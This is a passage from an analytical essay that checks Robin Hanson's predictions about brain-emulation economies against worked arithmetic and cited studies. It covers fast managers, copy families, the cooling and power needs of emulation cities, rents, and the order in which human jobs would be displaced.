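The drawback is that the whole team ages together. If one member's skills go out of date, a replacement has to learn the others' habits, so it may be cheaper to replace all five. Hanson expects teams in large labor markets to start together, end or retire together, and almost never break up, with less coordination in small specialties. These predictions follow from the cost of rebuilding a team. He also claims that members of mass-market teams will mostly socialize with each other, but that is a guess about psychology.

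### Fast managers

Hanson expects managers to run faster than their staff and to supervise more people. A manager running at eight times the staff's speed has 480 subjective minutes in every hour, enough to give 64 workers 7.5 minutes each. A manager running at the staff's speed could give that much time to only eight workers. The faster manager's hardware also costs eight times as much. If an hour of work at human speed costs $20 including rest, the faster manager costs $160 an hour, and supervision costs $2.50 per hour of staff work in both cases.

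Fast managers let a firm have fewer layers of management. At human speed, a firm with 4,096 workers needs 585 managers in four layers of 512, 64, eight and one. With 64 managers at eight times human speed, it needs only one more layer, a boss. The boss has to run at 64 times human speed, because each of the 64 passes up as many problems as eight ordinary managers would. Hardware for all 65 costs as much as it would for 576 managers at human speed, so the firm saves almost nothing on computing. But information from the workers now reaches the boss in two steps instead of four. If a tenth of the important information is lost at each step, the boss receives 81% of it instead of 66%. The boss can also think about a question for a subjective hour and answer within a minute.

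Hanson gave a smaller example in his 2012 talk. A company with 256 workers in teams of four needs 64 team leaders and another 21 managers in three layers above them. One boss running at 21 times human speed could do the work of all 21 of those managers.

Both examples assume that managers spend their time reading and thinking. When a fast manager talks with a slower worker, the conversation can go only as fast as the worker speaks, and the manager occupies expensive hardware throughout.

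| Share of the 7.5 minutes that is live conversation | Workers per manager at a speed-up of 8 | Cost of supervision per hour of staff work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | $2.50 |
| A tenth | 38 | $4.25 |
| Half | 14 | $11.25 |
| All | 8 | $20.00 |

If a manager slows down to the worker's speed for each conversation, the cost falls back to $2.50, provided somebody else can use the spare hardware. The conversation still takes up the same part of the hour, so the manager in the third row still has only 14 workers. Fast managers therefore suit work that people can report in writing or on recordings. Hanson also expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart. The arithmetic supports a moderate gap where people talk a lot, but it does not explain why the gap would be a factor of eight.

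Fast managers' need for rest is another difficulty. A manager who runs eight times as fast as the staff finishes a twelve-hour day in 90 minutes of the staff's time, then rests for the next 90. Two managers therefore have to alternate, and each misses half of what happens.

It might be simpler to run everybody fast. Sixteen workers at 16 times human speed do as much in a day as 256 at human speed, and they need only four team leaders and a boss. On the hardware costed earlier, an emulation with 20,000 chips can run at about five times human speed for no extra rent. But Hanson argues that most tasks are needed by a certain time, with little reward for finishing much sooner, and that fast emulations need expensive central locations to talk to each other easily. A large speed gap between managers and staff therefore makes most sense where the staff have to keep pace with something slow, such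 as trucks, patients or human customers.

### Copies of the boss

A single fast boss remembers every conversation but can hold only one live conversation at a time. Running 64 copies of the boss allows 64 conversations at once, but each copy remembers only its own.

Copying a good boss could be worth a lot. At one company that employed technology-based service workers, replacing a boss from the worst tenth with one from the best tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a worker to a team of nine. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive. The copies would plan products, check code and negotiate with suppliers. Firms usually face a principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work wants something different from the person paying for it. Patel thinks this problem would disappear inside such a firm, because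 every manager would want what the chief executive wants.

His essay is about AI descended from language models, not emulations, and he is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. It also relies on a central AI that absorbs what all the copies have learned, which emulated people probably couldn't do. Hanson thinks two emulations might read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, but he assumes nobody can combine two sets of memories. Copies of an emulated boss would therefore still write reports and hold meetings, though with colleagues who reason exactly as they do.

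Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations could form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. To build a superorganism, somebody saves a promising emulation and tests copies of it in staged situations until its loyalties are clear. Every later copy of that saved state starts with the same loyalties. Experience could change them, so each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one.

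Shulman thinks enough people would agree to this. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might value a cause above their own survival, as a soldier does. Competition would favor superorganisms. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one group outbid everyone else for computers. A superorganism could also easily limit its numbers, and so recover the cost of training, because no member would secretly copy itself for private gain.

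Shulman doesn't specifically discuss employers and employees. His argument about shared aims applies to a firm only if the aim the copies share is the firm's success. Two copies who each want to be chief executive are rivals because they have the same ambition.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that values are usually more unified on a small scale than on a large one, more in a single brain than in a large family or a species, and more in a team or firm than in a nation. Copies with different jobs adapt to them and drift apart. Using a single version for every job would avoid this, but the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might make them less agile. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would bring most of the gains at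 lower cost, particularly since an emulation can agree to the terms of its life before it is created. He concedes that copies of one intensively trained worker will find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

Whether a firm should replace a worker daily with the original version or let it keep learning depends on the job. If a worker improves steadily and is 10% more productive after a year, a firm that replaces it daily loses about 5% of that year's output. Replacement is worthwhile only if it saves more than that by reducing theft, slacking and supervision. This is plausible for guards, auditors and anyone with access to the payroll, but much less plausible for designers. Shulman's method also allows for learning, because a firm can save a new version from time to time, but it has to test each one.

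### Local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can run an economy from the center, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025) models when this argument fails. In one example, the local managers of a café chain can put effort into learning what their neighborhoods like. A manager who owns the café keeps part of the benefit even if relations with headquarters break down, so ownership encourages this effort. But if headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them all.

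Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the fraction of that value a manager could get alone, without headquarters. If headquarters can process information about only K of the N cafés, and the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort 3.1 times as valuable for central ownership to be better if headquarters can keep track of four cafés, but only 1.24 times if it can keep track of all ten. When managers can't pass on their local knowledge, local ownership is always better in the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make knowledge easier to transfer and to increase K, which would lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

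Emulation would have some of the same effects. A fast boss increases K. Copying a café manager brings her local knowledge to headquarters, if she agrees or the firm owns her. But the knowledge is still in a person's head, so headquarters has to ask the copy questions instead of searching a database. The copy also stops learning about the neighborhood once it leaves.

The evidence that cheaper information favors central control comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies scheduled when each store mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. The share of US retail sales and employment at single-location businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk, so information technology explains only some of that change. The cookie example shows that headquarters can take over routine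 decisions, which are the easiest to centralize.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two studies that compare teams of AI agents with single agents. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language models frequently fail to beat one good agent and can even be less accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a single search agent outperformed search by several agents. These results suggest that splitting work among similar minds creates coordination problems, which emulations would have too. They don't suggest that one emulation should do everything, because a developer can give a single AI agent more tools and more documents to read at once, while an emulation has a human's working memory however fast it runs. A large task therefore needs either a long subjective time or many emulations.

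### Copy families as owners and relatives

In most firms, employees would come from a few well-known copy families. Hanson expects families to buy shares in the firms that employ them, and thinks these shares and the families' reputations will build trust. Firms could then teach workers unusual methods, and workers would focus on being useful instead of looking good in evaluations.

Reputation gives a family of copies a strong reason to police its own members, even if the thief doesn't care about it. If a family has 10 million copies who each work 2,000 hours a year and earn $2 an hour above cost, it makes $40 billion a year. A scandal that drives away 1% of its customers for a year costs it $400 million, far more than most employees could steal.

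Owning shares in a firm would do less than Hanson suggests to deter a family's copies from enriching the family at the firm's expense. Suppose a copy can get $100 for the family in a way that costs the firm $150. If the family owns 10% of the firm, it loses $15 on its shares and comes out $85 ahead. The scheme is profitable unless the family owns at least two-thirds of the firm. Buying into firms is thus one of Hanson's more conjectural forecasts, and it would work mainly for families that own a large part of a small firm.

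Close relations also make supervision worse. *Blood and Money* (Noe 2012) models family firms in which people value a relative's gains in proportion to how closely they are related. Relatives have less reason to monitor each other, so managers divert more money and monitoring costs rise. Suppose an owner can recover $100 from a dishonest manager. If the manager is a stranger, checking is worthwhile up to a cost of $100. If the owner values the manager's money half as much as her own, the limit is $50. If she values it equally, because the manager is her copy, checking is never worthwhile. When outsiders own the firm, two such copies may be loyal to each other at the shareholders' expense. Hanson expects favoritism within copy families to be a bigger problem than family favoritism is today, and thinks emulations will need strong rules against it.

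Evidence from existing family firms is mixed. One study cited in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Extended Family* found that family firms perform better than others. Another found that firms still owned by the founding family do significantly worse than non-family firms if they have few independent directors, and that the most valuable firms balance the family with outsiders. An emulation firm could copy that balance by choosing its auditors from a different family than its managers.

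Mixing emulations copied from different people also reduces shared blind spots. If three unrelated reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a contract, and miss them independently, 0.8% get past all three. Three fresh copies of one reviewer will mostly miss the same errors, so close to 20% get through. Hanson expects work teams to be alike in traits such as age but varied in thinking style and sources of information, and this variety makes sense because it makes shared errors less likely.

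### How large firms would get

Hanson predicts that emulation firms will be larger and better managed than today's, with more specific job roles, higher market shares and lower markups. The prediction about job roles follows most directly from theory. Unlike a firm with one vacancy, a firm that needs 10,000 copies of a worker can afford to train that worker for a very narrow job.

The case for larger firms is weaker. Coase's argument compares the costs of dealing with people inside and outside the firm, and copying lowers both. Hanson describes how two negotiators who don't trust each other could share secrets. Each puts a short-task copy into a sealed computer, the copies talk freely, and only a one-bit answer comes out, such as whether the buyer's copy now agrees that the price is fair. Firms that can bargain so easily have less reason to merge. Fast managers do favor larger firms, but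 they mainly fix the loss of information between layers of management. Overcoming Bias' *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* examines why large organizations become inefficient and finds causes that don't sound insurmountable, though firms may not have overcome them yet. One explanation it discusses is that employees often don't understand the purpose of the firm's activities or their own small part in them, and a faster boss alone wouldn't change that.

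Higher market shares can accompany lower markups only under certain kinds of competition. In the Cournot model used earlier for copy families, a firm that triples its market share also triples its markup as a share of the price. If firms instead sell nearly identical products and compete on price, the cheapest producer can win almost all the customers but can't charge much more than the next cheapest firm's cost, so a 3% cost advantage limits its markup to about 3%. This second kind of competition is more likely if, as Hanson predicts, there is less product variety and more attention to cost than today.

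Patel also expects larger firms, but doubts that one will absorb the whole economy. A firm needs an outside measure of whether its plans succeed, and profits and losses provide it. As a firm grows, more of its decisions depend on its own targets and internal prices, which can drift from what customers would pay for. Copies of one boss would make this worse, since they would tend to believe in the same bad plan.

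Copying worsens one conflict in Patel's firm, between the managers, who know the business thoroughly, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing about it. Hanson expects an emulation economy to give more support to hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a firm against its managers' wishes. If all the managers are copies of one person, the buyer can replace them in a day with copies of someone else, but the new managers will have to learn the business from the staff.

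## Working out the shape of cities

If two managers run at 1,000 times human speed and sit 1,500 kilometers apart, each waits at least ten subjective seconds for a reply, because light takes ten milliseconds to make the round trip. Fast emulations therefore have a strong reason to crowd together. How tightly they can crowd depends on how much heat the city can remove, and whether they do depends on the price of space and power.

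### How far apart emulations can talk

A person takes about 0.1 seconds to react, so a shorter delay in a conversation feels natural. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person, 0.1 subjective seconds last 0.1 milliseconds. Light covers 30 kilometers in that time, and a signal has to go there and back, so two such emulations must be within 15 kilometers of each other to talk naturally. Hanson gives the same figure. In general, the limit is 15,000 kilometers divided by the speed-up. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fiber, which shortens the limit by about a third.

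| Speed-up | Real time in 0.1 subjective seconds | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Through fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |
| 8 | 12.5 milliseconds | 1,900 km | 1,250 km |
| 64 | 1.6 milliseconds | 230 km | 160 km |
| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 10 km |
| 8,000 | 12.5 microseconds | 1.9 km | 1.25 km |
| 1 million | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | 10 m |

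The limit isn't sharp. Phone companies accept a one-way delay of about 0.15 seconds, and by that standard emulations with a speed-up of 1,000 could talk from up to 45 kilometers apart. Delays from network equipment matter more at higher speed-ups. A switch that takes a microsecond to pass on a message adds an unnoticeable delay at a speed-up of 1,000, but a delay of one subjective second at a speed-up of a million.

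Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can all talk comfortably with one another only if their city is no more than about 15 kilometers across. They meet in virtual rooms by sending signals while their brains stay in place, so nobody commutes. But a 15-minute truck trip across the city takes more than ten subjective days, which is why Hanson expects emulations to make things very locally.

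An emulation could also work in a distant city by sending a copy of itself. The compressed brain costed earlier takes up 1.6 petabytes on 20,000 chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes data centers in which each AI chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second link. If each of the 20,000 chips had such a link to the other city, the transfer would take 0.8 seconds, or 13 subjective minutes at a speed-up of 1,000. The original would learn about the trip only from the copy's reports.

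A commenter on *Em City By Combo Auction*, a post on Hanson's blog, expected such delays to lead distant communities to keep their own copies of the information they need and to take on jobs that leave a long subjective time between getting a contract and delivering the result. Law firms and design studios could tolerate that wait, but a surgical team could not.

### Getting the heat out

When a cube of hardware doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so each square meter of surface has to let out twice as much heat. In a 2013 post on pipes, Hanson proposes that large, dense cities could handle this heat with a branching design, like an animal's blood vessels.

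Suppose a thin pipe cools a block of hardware one meter wide. Eight of these blocks make a cube two meters wide, with a thicker pipe to feed the eight thin ones. Eight of those cubes make a four-meter cube, with a still thicker pipe. If each size of pipe fills the same share of the volume, the total share taken up by pipes rises by a fixed amount every time the city doubles in width, so it grows with the logarithm of the city's volume. The idea comes from engineering work such as *Deterministic tree networks for fluid flow* (Bejan and Errera, 1997), which shows how to shape each block so that fluid flows between it and a single point with the least resistance. The same method works at every scale.

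A cube one kilometer wide is ten doublings wider than a one-meter block. If pipes fill half of the cube, with one size of pipe per doubling, each size takes 5% of the volume. In a city ten times as wide, with a thousand times the volume, pipes would fill 67%. This share can't rise forever, but a reply under Hanson's *City Travel Scaling* points out that engineers can also raise the pressure. The cost of cooling then rises with the logarithm of the city's size, and the pipes need not fill the whole city.

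All this heat still has to cross the city's outer surface. Earley (2020) shows in *Engines of Parsimony* that if each square meter of surface can let through only a limited amount of energy, the output of a large conventional computer grows only with its surface area, and that of the best possible reversible computer grows with the square root of area times volume. Doubling a computer's width multiplies its volume by eight, but multiplies its output by only four if it is conventional and by at most 5.7 if it is reversible. Hanson's pipes delay this limit but don't remove it, because if each size of pipe keeps the same share of the volume, fluid in the largest pipes has to move twice as fast every time the city doubles in width.

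### A terawatt in a cubic kilometer

A city one kilometer wide, long and high that gives off 1 kilowatt of heat per cubic meter would give off a terawatt in total. Hanson suggests that pipes might carry in ice slurry and carry out nearly boiling water. Melting a kilogram of ice absorbs 334 kilojoules, and heating the water to 100 °C absorbs another 419. At 753 kilojoules a kilogram, the city would need about 1.3 million kilograms of ice a second, or 1,300 cubic meters once melted.

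Solid ice won't flow through a pipe, so the real figure is higher. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ice Slurry* (2004) covers mixtures with 10% to 50% ice by mass.

| Coolant | Heat absorbed per kilogram | Flow needed for a terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ice, leaving as boiling water | 753 kJ | 1,300 m³ a second |
| Slurry with 50% ice, leaving as boiling water | 586 kJ | 1,700 |
| Slurry with 30% ice, leaving as boiling water | 519 kJ | 1,900 |
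| Water at 20 °C, leaving as boiling water | 335 kJ | 3,000 |
| Water at 45 °C, leaving at 55 °C | 42 kJ | 24,000 |

The Rhine carries about 2,200 cubic meters a second into the Netherlands, so a city cooled with 30% slurry would need most of a large river. Slurry requires about a third less flow than water at 20 °C, but making the ice takes electricity. If a refrigerator removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity, making the slurry takes about 90 gigawatts, or 9% of the city's power. Slurry is therefore worthwhile only if the space the pipes occupy is very expensive.

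Data center designers in 2026 are moving toward warmer coolant instead. According to Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip can be cooled with water that enters the rack at 45 °C. In all 19 climate zones they studied, outdoor air can cool 49 °C water without refrigeration at least 99.5% of the time, and if the system also evaporates water, 33 °C is enough. These designers have plenty of room for pipes and want to save electricity, whereas Hanson's would use extra electricity to save room.

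Zhang and colleagues find that servers also draw more power when their coolant is warmer, so the temperature that minimizes cooling energy doesn't always minimize total energy use. The far more efficient chips in Hanson's scenario would have a similar problem, because the minimum heat from erasing a bit is proportional to absolute temperature, making it 27% higher at 100 °C than at 20 °C.

### Would half the city be pipes?

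Hanson bases this figure on the even split of costs described earlier, because he expects the main cooling expense to be pipes and the space that holds them. But a share of the budget isn't the same as a share of the volume, so the flow of coolant is a useful check on the figure.

In the terawatt city, a flow of 1,300 cubic meters a second moving at 2 meters a second needs a pipe with a cross-section of 650 square meters. One such pipe in and another out, each a kilometer long, fill about 0.13% of the city. If each of the ten sizes of pipe takes up the same share, together they fill 1.3%, so plumbing would take up very little of the city at 1 kilowatt per cubic meter.

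Pipes would fill half the volume of a city that gave off about 40 kilowatts of heat per cubic meter. Microsoft puts about 140 kilowatts into each rack at its newest sites. A rack takes up roughly 1.5 cubic meters, so it uses over 90 kilowatts per cubic meter. A city that was half racks and half pipes, with no aisles, would average about 47, so Hanson's figure is about right for 2025 hardware packed this tightly. A cubic kilometer of such a city would give off more than 40 terawatts, twice as much power as humanity uses today.

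Nobody builds anything like the terawatt city yet. If a rack needs 5 square meters of floor including aisles, and each story is 6 meters high, a hall full of 140-kilowatt racks averages about 5 kilowatts per cubic meter. The terawatt city has a lower power density than that. It differs from existing data centers in its height, since even Microsoft's halls have only two stories. Power per rack is also rising quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that next-generation racks may draw up to 130 kilowatts, almost 19 times the 2021 level, and that projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts are increasingly common.

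### Where the heat goes and the power comes from

Hanson concludes that cooling doesn't seem to limit the size of cities, at least where there are big reservoirs of cool air or water, though most of the difficulty is in having such reservoirs.

Dry coolers, which pass heat straight to outdoor air, use almost no water, but to remove a terawatt of heat they would have to warm about 80 million cubic meters of air by 10 °C every second. A city could also evaporate water, which takes less water than heating it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaporative systems use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature. A terawatt city would therefore lose between 110 and 730 cubic meters of water a second to the air, at most a third of the flow of the Rhine. A coastal city could heat seawater instead. If it returned the water 10 °C warmer, it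 would need about 25,000 cubic meters a second, an eighth of the flow of the Amazon.

Releasing the heat into the air would warm the surrounding region. Hackaday describes a study that predicts about 2 °C of warming on average around today's data centers, but no before-and-after measurements confirm it, and some commenters thought the paper was badly wrong. The effect of a terawatt is more certain, because it equals the sunlight that 4,000 square kilometers of the Earth's surface and the air above it absorb on average.

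Spread over the whole planet, a terawatt is only 0.002 watts per square meter. But if energy use doubled every month along with output, after ten months it would be 2 watts per square meter, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air.

Supplying the power is at least as hard. A terawatt is more than a quarter of the world's electricity. To power a one-terawatt city with a footprint of one square kilometer, solar farms that average 10 watts per square meter of land would have to cover 100,000 square kilometers, an area the size of Iceland. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that today's data centers also need land well beyond the campus, for power plants and transmission lines. Janosov (2026) estimates in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* that under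 present limits on grids, land and climate, the United States has room for tens of gigawatts of new large data centers, at most a tenth of what a one-terawatt city would need.

On the hardware costed earlier, a terawatt would run only about 55,000 emulations at human speed. If computers became as efficient as the brain, which uses 20 watts, a terawatt would run 50 billion at human speed or 50 million at 1,000 times human speed. At the same 1 kilowatt per cubic meter, a full city 15 kilometers across and one kilometer high could hold almost nine billion of these fast emulations, but it would need solar farms covering slightly more than the area of Russia. For emulations at Hanson's typical speed, heat and power would limit a city's population long before the space within talking distance did.

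### Who gets the center

Economists explain city rents by asking how much each user would pay to be a little closer to the center. The user who would pay the most for each kilometer closer gets the innermost space, and everyone else settles farther out in order of their bids.

For emulations, the main benefit of a central location is less time spent waiting for signals. Suppose meetings take place on computers at the city's center, and each participant waits for a signal to make one round trip every five subjective seconds. At a speed-up of 1,000, every kilometer from the center adds 6.7 subjective milliseconds to each wait, or 0.13% of meeting time. Suppose a cubic meter holds enough hardware to run one emulation at that speed, or a thousand at human speed. At the running cost of $10 per subjective hour used earlier, this hardware costs $10,000 an hour, so an emulation that spends half its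 working time in live meetings would pay $6.70 an hour per cubic meter to be a kilometer closer.

The next table assumes that the city is 15 kilometers across and that space at the edge is free. Rent at any point is then the sum of the bids from there to the edge.

| User | Speed-up | Share of work in live meetings | Hourly bid per m³ to be 1 km closer | Distance from center | Hourly rent per m³ at the inner edge |
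|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 64,000 | half | $427 | 0 to 0.5 km | $317 |
| Division managers | 8,000 | half | $53 | 0.5 to 2 km | $103 |
| Designers | 1,000 | half | $6.70 | 2 to 5 km | $23 |
| Contract drafters | 1,000 | a tenth | $1.30 | 5 to 7.5 km | $3 |
| Archived copies | paused | none | none | outside | none |

The bid per cubic meter is proportional to speed. A manager who runs eight times as fast as a designer needs eight times the hardware, and so eight times the space, but loses 64 times as much money to delay per kilometer. Managers can therefore outbid designers for every cubic meter near the center. Hanson likewise expects city centers to house the faster emulations and those whose tasks are most interconnected.

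He makes an exception for the very fastest emulations, who are often on the outskirts. At a speed-up of a million, colleagues must be within 15 meters of each other to talk comfortably. A small team at that speed whose members talk mostly to each other gains nothing from the millions of emulations around it, so it should go wherever power is cheap. *Em City By Combo Auction* also puts emulations with physical bodies outside the center, where they work in mines and factories.

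### Rent and the wage floor

Space is part of the running cost, so rent raises the wage floor. At the very center, rent of $317 a cubic meter adds 32 cents to each $10 hour of running time, or 63 cents to each $20 hour of work. It adds less than 5 cents for a designer. A worker at the center must earn more than one at the edge, but the landowner gets the difference.

These rents are surprisingly low. In a city small enough for comfortable conversation, most workers lose little time to waits, so they will pay little to shorten them. Land would affect wages much more if the same work were worth more anywhere in the city than outside it. If being in the city raised output by 10% and suitable sites were scarce, owners could charge up to another $1,000 an hour per cubic meter, which would raise the wage floor from $20 to $22.

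In *Infrastructure*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects high rents in city centers to lead to taller buildings that also extend deeper underground, and to denser computing devices even if these cost more for the same work. In the example, a device of half the usual size would save 16 cents of rent per running hour at the center, so it would be worth using if it raised other costs by less than 1.6%. Among the contract drafters it would save less than a fifth of a cent. Waiting time alone therefore gives little reason to use different hardware in the center, and high rents throughout the city would favor dense devices everywhere.

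Hardware near the city center would be newer for a similar reason. Suppose the computing that fits in a cubic meter doubles every two years. In the city center, the rent for each hour of emulation would then be four times as high on a four-year-old device as on a new one, $1.27 instead of 32 cents. The owner would do better to sell the old device to someone farther out. Hanson also expects lighter devices on higher floors, since they need less structural support.

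His cooling plan for the center is harder to reconcile with the rest. *Em City By Combo Auction* describes air cooling on the outskirts, water cooling closer in, and perhaps molten salt very close to the center. The salts engineers use as coolants melt well above 100 °C, so central chips would have to run much hotter than in the design with near-boiling water. *Infrastructure* predicts that an emulation city's temperatures, pressures and chemicals would be toxic to humans, who would have to stay out of most of the city.

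Ordinary property sales might allocate this space badly, because a plot's value depends on its neighbors. Suppose a firm values two adjoining plots at $200 as a pair but at only $60 each on their own, and a rival offers $75 for each. The firm would have to bid more than $75 for each plot, and it would lose money if it won only one. In a combinatorial auction, it could bid once for the pair. Hanson suggests running whole emulation cities this way. Bidders could specify a plot's shape, power and cooling, vibration, distance from particular neighbors, and the chance of an explosion there that also destroys distant backups. He expects the first emulation cities to be more open to such a change than comfortable modern ones.

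### What a bigger city gains

Larger human cities are more productive per person. Mindscape's *Luis Bettencourt on the universal properties of self organizing cities* (2026) summarizes the physicist's argument that output, patents, infrastructure and walking speed follow power laws in a city's population, and that network theory can explain why. Bettencourt's model predicts that total output rises with population to the power 7/6. Goff explains in *Urban Scaling Reconsidered* that average wages then rise by 12% when a city's population doubles.

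Popular accounts sometimes overstate these agglomeration gains. The Santa Fe Institute's *The cloud-like geometry behind city scaling* (2021) gives an exponent of 1.2 for output and says that a city produces about 120% more per person than a city half its size, but that exponent implies about 15% more. Goff (2026), in *Urban Scaling*, reports that most analyses find weaker scaling than Bettencourt's model predicts.

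Even a correctly measured exponent may overstate the benefit of crowding. Gomez-Lievano (2024) notes that productive people may move to large cities, and that under some conditions chance alone can make larger cities look more productive. The movement of productive people is especially relevant to emulations. If New York is productive partly because the best lawyers live there, an emulation economy can get that part of the gain in every city by copying the best lawyer. Only the gain from interaction would still depend on the size of the city.

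On the other hand, interaction should be easier in an emulation city. In *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson describes a pattern from the physicist Geoffrey West's book *Scale*. If 1,600 people visit a place once a month from 4 kilometers away, only about 400 do so from 8 kilometers away. Emulations within talking distance of each other wouldn't have this drop in visits, though each would still have limited time for meetings.

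Hanson argues that the extra value produced in larger cities can easily pay for their extra cooling, but this depends on the exponent. Consider again the city whose pipes grow from 50% to 67% of its volume when it becomes ten times as wide, and suppose that a cubic meter costs the same whether it holds pipes or hardware. Output per dollar nearly doubles with an exponent of 7/6 but falls by about 8% with an exponent of 1.05. The larger city produces more per dollar only if the exponent is above about 1.06.

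### One city or many

Costs also rise as human cities grow. *Urban costs around the world* (Rosenthal-Kay 2026) finds that they rise at a rate that depends on commuting costs and on how easily a city can expand up and out, and that these costs have left large productivity gains unrealized. Emulations in virtual offices don't commute, which removes one of the main reasons people don't all live in a few enormous cities. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to live in a few big city-states.

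The need for cheap power, cold water and empty land favors several cities over one, since no single place has enough of them. Suppose splitting one giant city into ten equal ones made an emulation economy's power and cooling 30% cheaper. The table compares the economy's output per dollar after the split under different exponents.

| Exponent | Output lost through smaller cities | Change in output per dollar if energy and cooling are 4% of costs | If they are 50% of costs |
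|---|---|---|---|
| 7/6 | 32% | −31% | −20% |
| 1.05 | 11% | −10% | +5% |
| 1.02 | 4.5% | −3% | +12% |

Today electricity is about 4% of the rental cost, so a single city is better in every row. With Hanson's even split between hardware and energy, cheap power is far more valuable, and ten cities are better unless the gains from crowding are strong. His forecast of reversible computers thus weakens his forecast of a few giant cities. Governments might also prefer several cities, because one bomb or failed cooling system could do enormous damage to an economy concentrated in one place.

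### What data centers show

Companies that build AI data centers already face a version of this choice. In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck inside a site. *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) explains that the distance between racks slows communication, so Microsoft connects racks to others above and below them as well as to their neighbors. This supports Hanson's prediction that fast computing will favor dense, three-dimensional buildings.

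The locations of AI data centers suggest that emulation cities would form where power is cheap. Microsoft chose its Atlanta site partly for its reliable grid power. Its largest training jobs are also starting to need more power and space than any single facility can provide, so it has linked Atlanta to a site in Wisconsin about 1,000 kilometers away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the dedicated fiber-optic cables between them. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to make the round trip, so emulations at the two sites could talk naturally while running at up to 10 times human speed. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) reports that clustering data centers strains the regional grid.

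Today's AI data centers are a poor guide to how emulations would spread out. A chatbot's users live in ordinary cities and don't notice a delay of 50 milliseconds, so its owner loses little by putting the computers wherever there is spare power. The chips that train a model need to be close to each other, but not to anybody else's chips. An emulation city's computers would also be its workforce, and would need to communicate quickly with clients, suppliers and rivals. High-speed trading firms are a better comparison, since they rent space beside a stock exchange's computers to save microseconds.

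Goff observes that people in denser cities make more cell phone calls, which suggests that calls add to local contact rather than replace it. For humans, this is evidence that better communication won't make cities unnecessary. It may not apply to emulations, whose virtual meetings would be as good as any other kind and could take place over any distance that signals cross quickly enough.

Speed therefore affects the number of cities more than anything else does. On the chips costed earlier, an emulation can run about five times as fast as a person, and at that speed it could talk comfortably with someone 2,000 kilometers away over fiber. The first emulations would therefore have little reason to live in the same city, and where data centers are built is a fairly good guide to where they would go. Hanson's crowded cities become likely only once emulations typically run at least hundreds of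 times as fast as people, which requires hardware that nobody has designed.

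## Tracing the displacement of human workers

An emulation can take a person's job once an hour of its work costs an employer less than an hour of the person's. An emulation running at five times human speed on the hardware costed earlier costs $8,000 per subjective hour, or $16,000 per hour of work if it rests half the time. Someone who costs an employer $32 million a year costs about the same per hour of work. By this test alone, the first emulation could already undercut a few chief executives and fund managers.

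The cost of the scan rules out starting with jobs that have only a few posts. If 50 such posts shared a $100 billion scan over ten years, the scan would add $100,000 to the cost of every hour of work, and each post would probably need a different person anyway. Emulations will therefore first displace large numbers of workers in well-paid jobs that need no body and have thousands of posts that copies of one trained mind can fill.

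### Which jobs go first

In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson guesses that janitors will keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations will lack ordinary bodies. The next table applies this reasoning to four trades, assuming that training an emulation costs $10 million, each job lasts ten years at 2,000 hours a year, and running costs halve every 1.6 years. Year zero is when an hour of emulated work costs $200, including the cost of rest.

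| Job | Hourly cost of a person | Training and robot body, per hour | Running cost at which the emulation is cheaper | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyer, 10,000 posts | $200 | 5 cents | $200 | 0 |
| Legal specialist, 3 posts | $200 | $167 for training | $33 | 4.1 |
| Clerk, a million posts | $30 | almost nothing | $30 | 4.4 |
| Janitor, a million posts | $20 | $15 for a body | $5 | 8.5 |

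The specialist earns as much as the lawyer but keeps the job four years longer, because the full cost of training is spread over only three posts. Low pay accounts for about five of the janitor's eight and a half years, and the cost of the robot body accounts for the rest. If the body cost $20 an hour or more, the janitor would keep the job however cheap chips became.

Emulations might not start by replacing the workers at the top of this list, because ordinary AI may already be doing the work of lawyers and clerks for less.

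### What slows the spread

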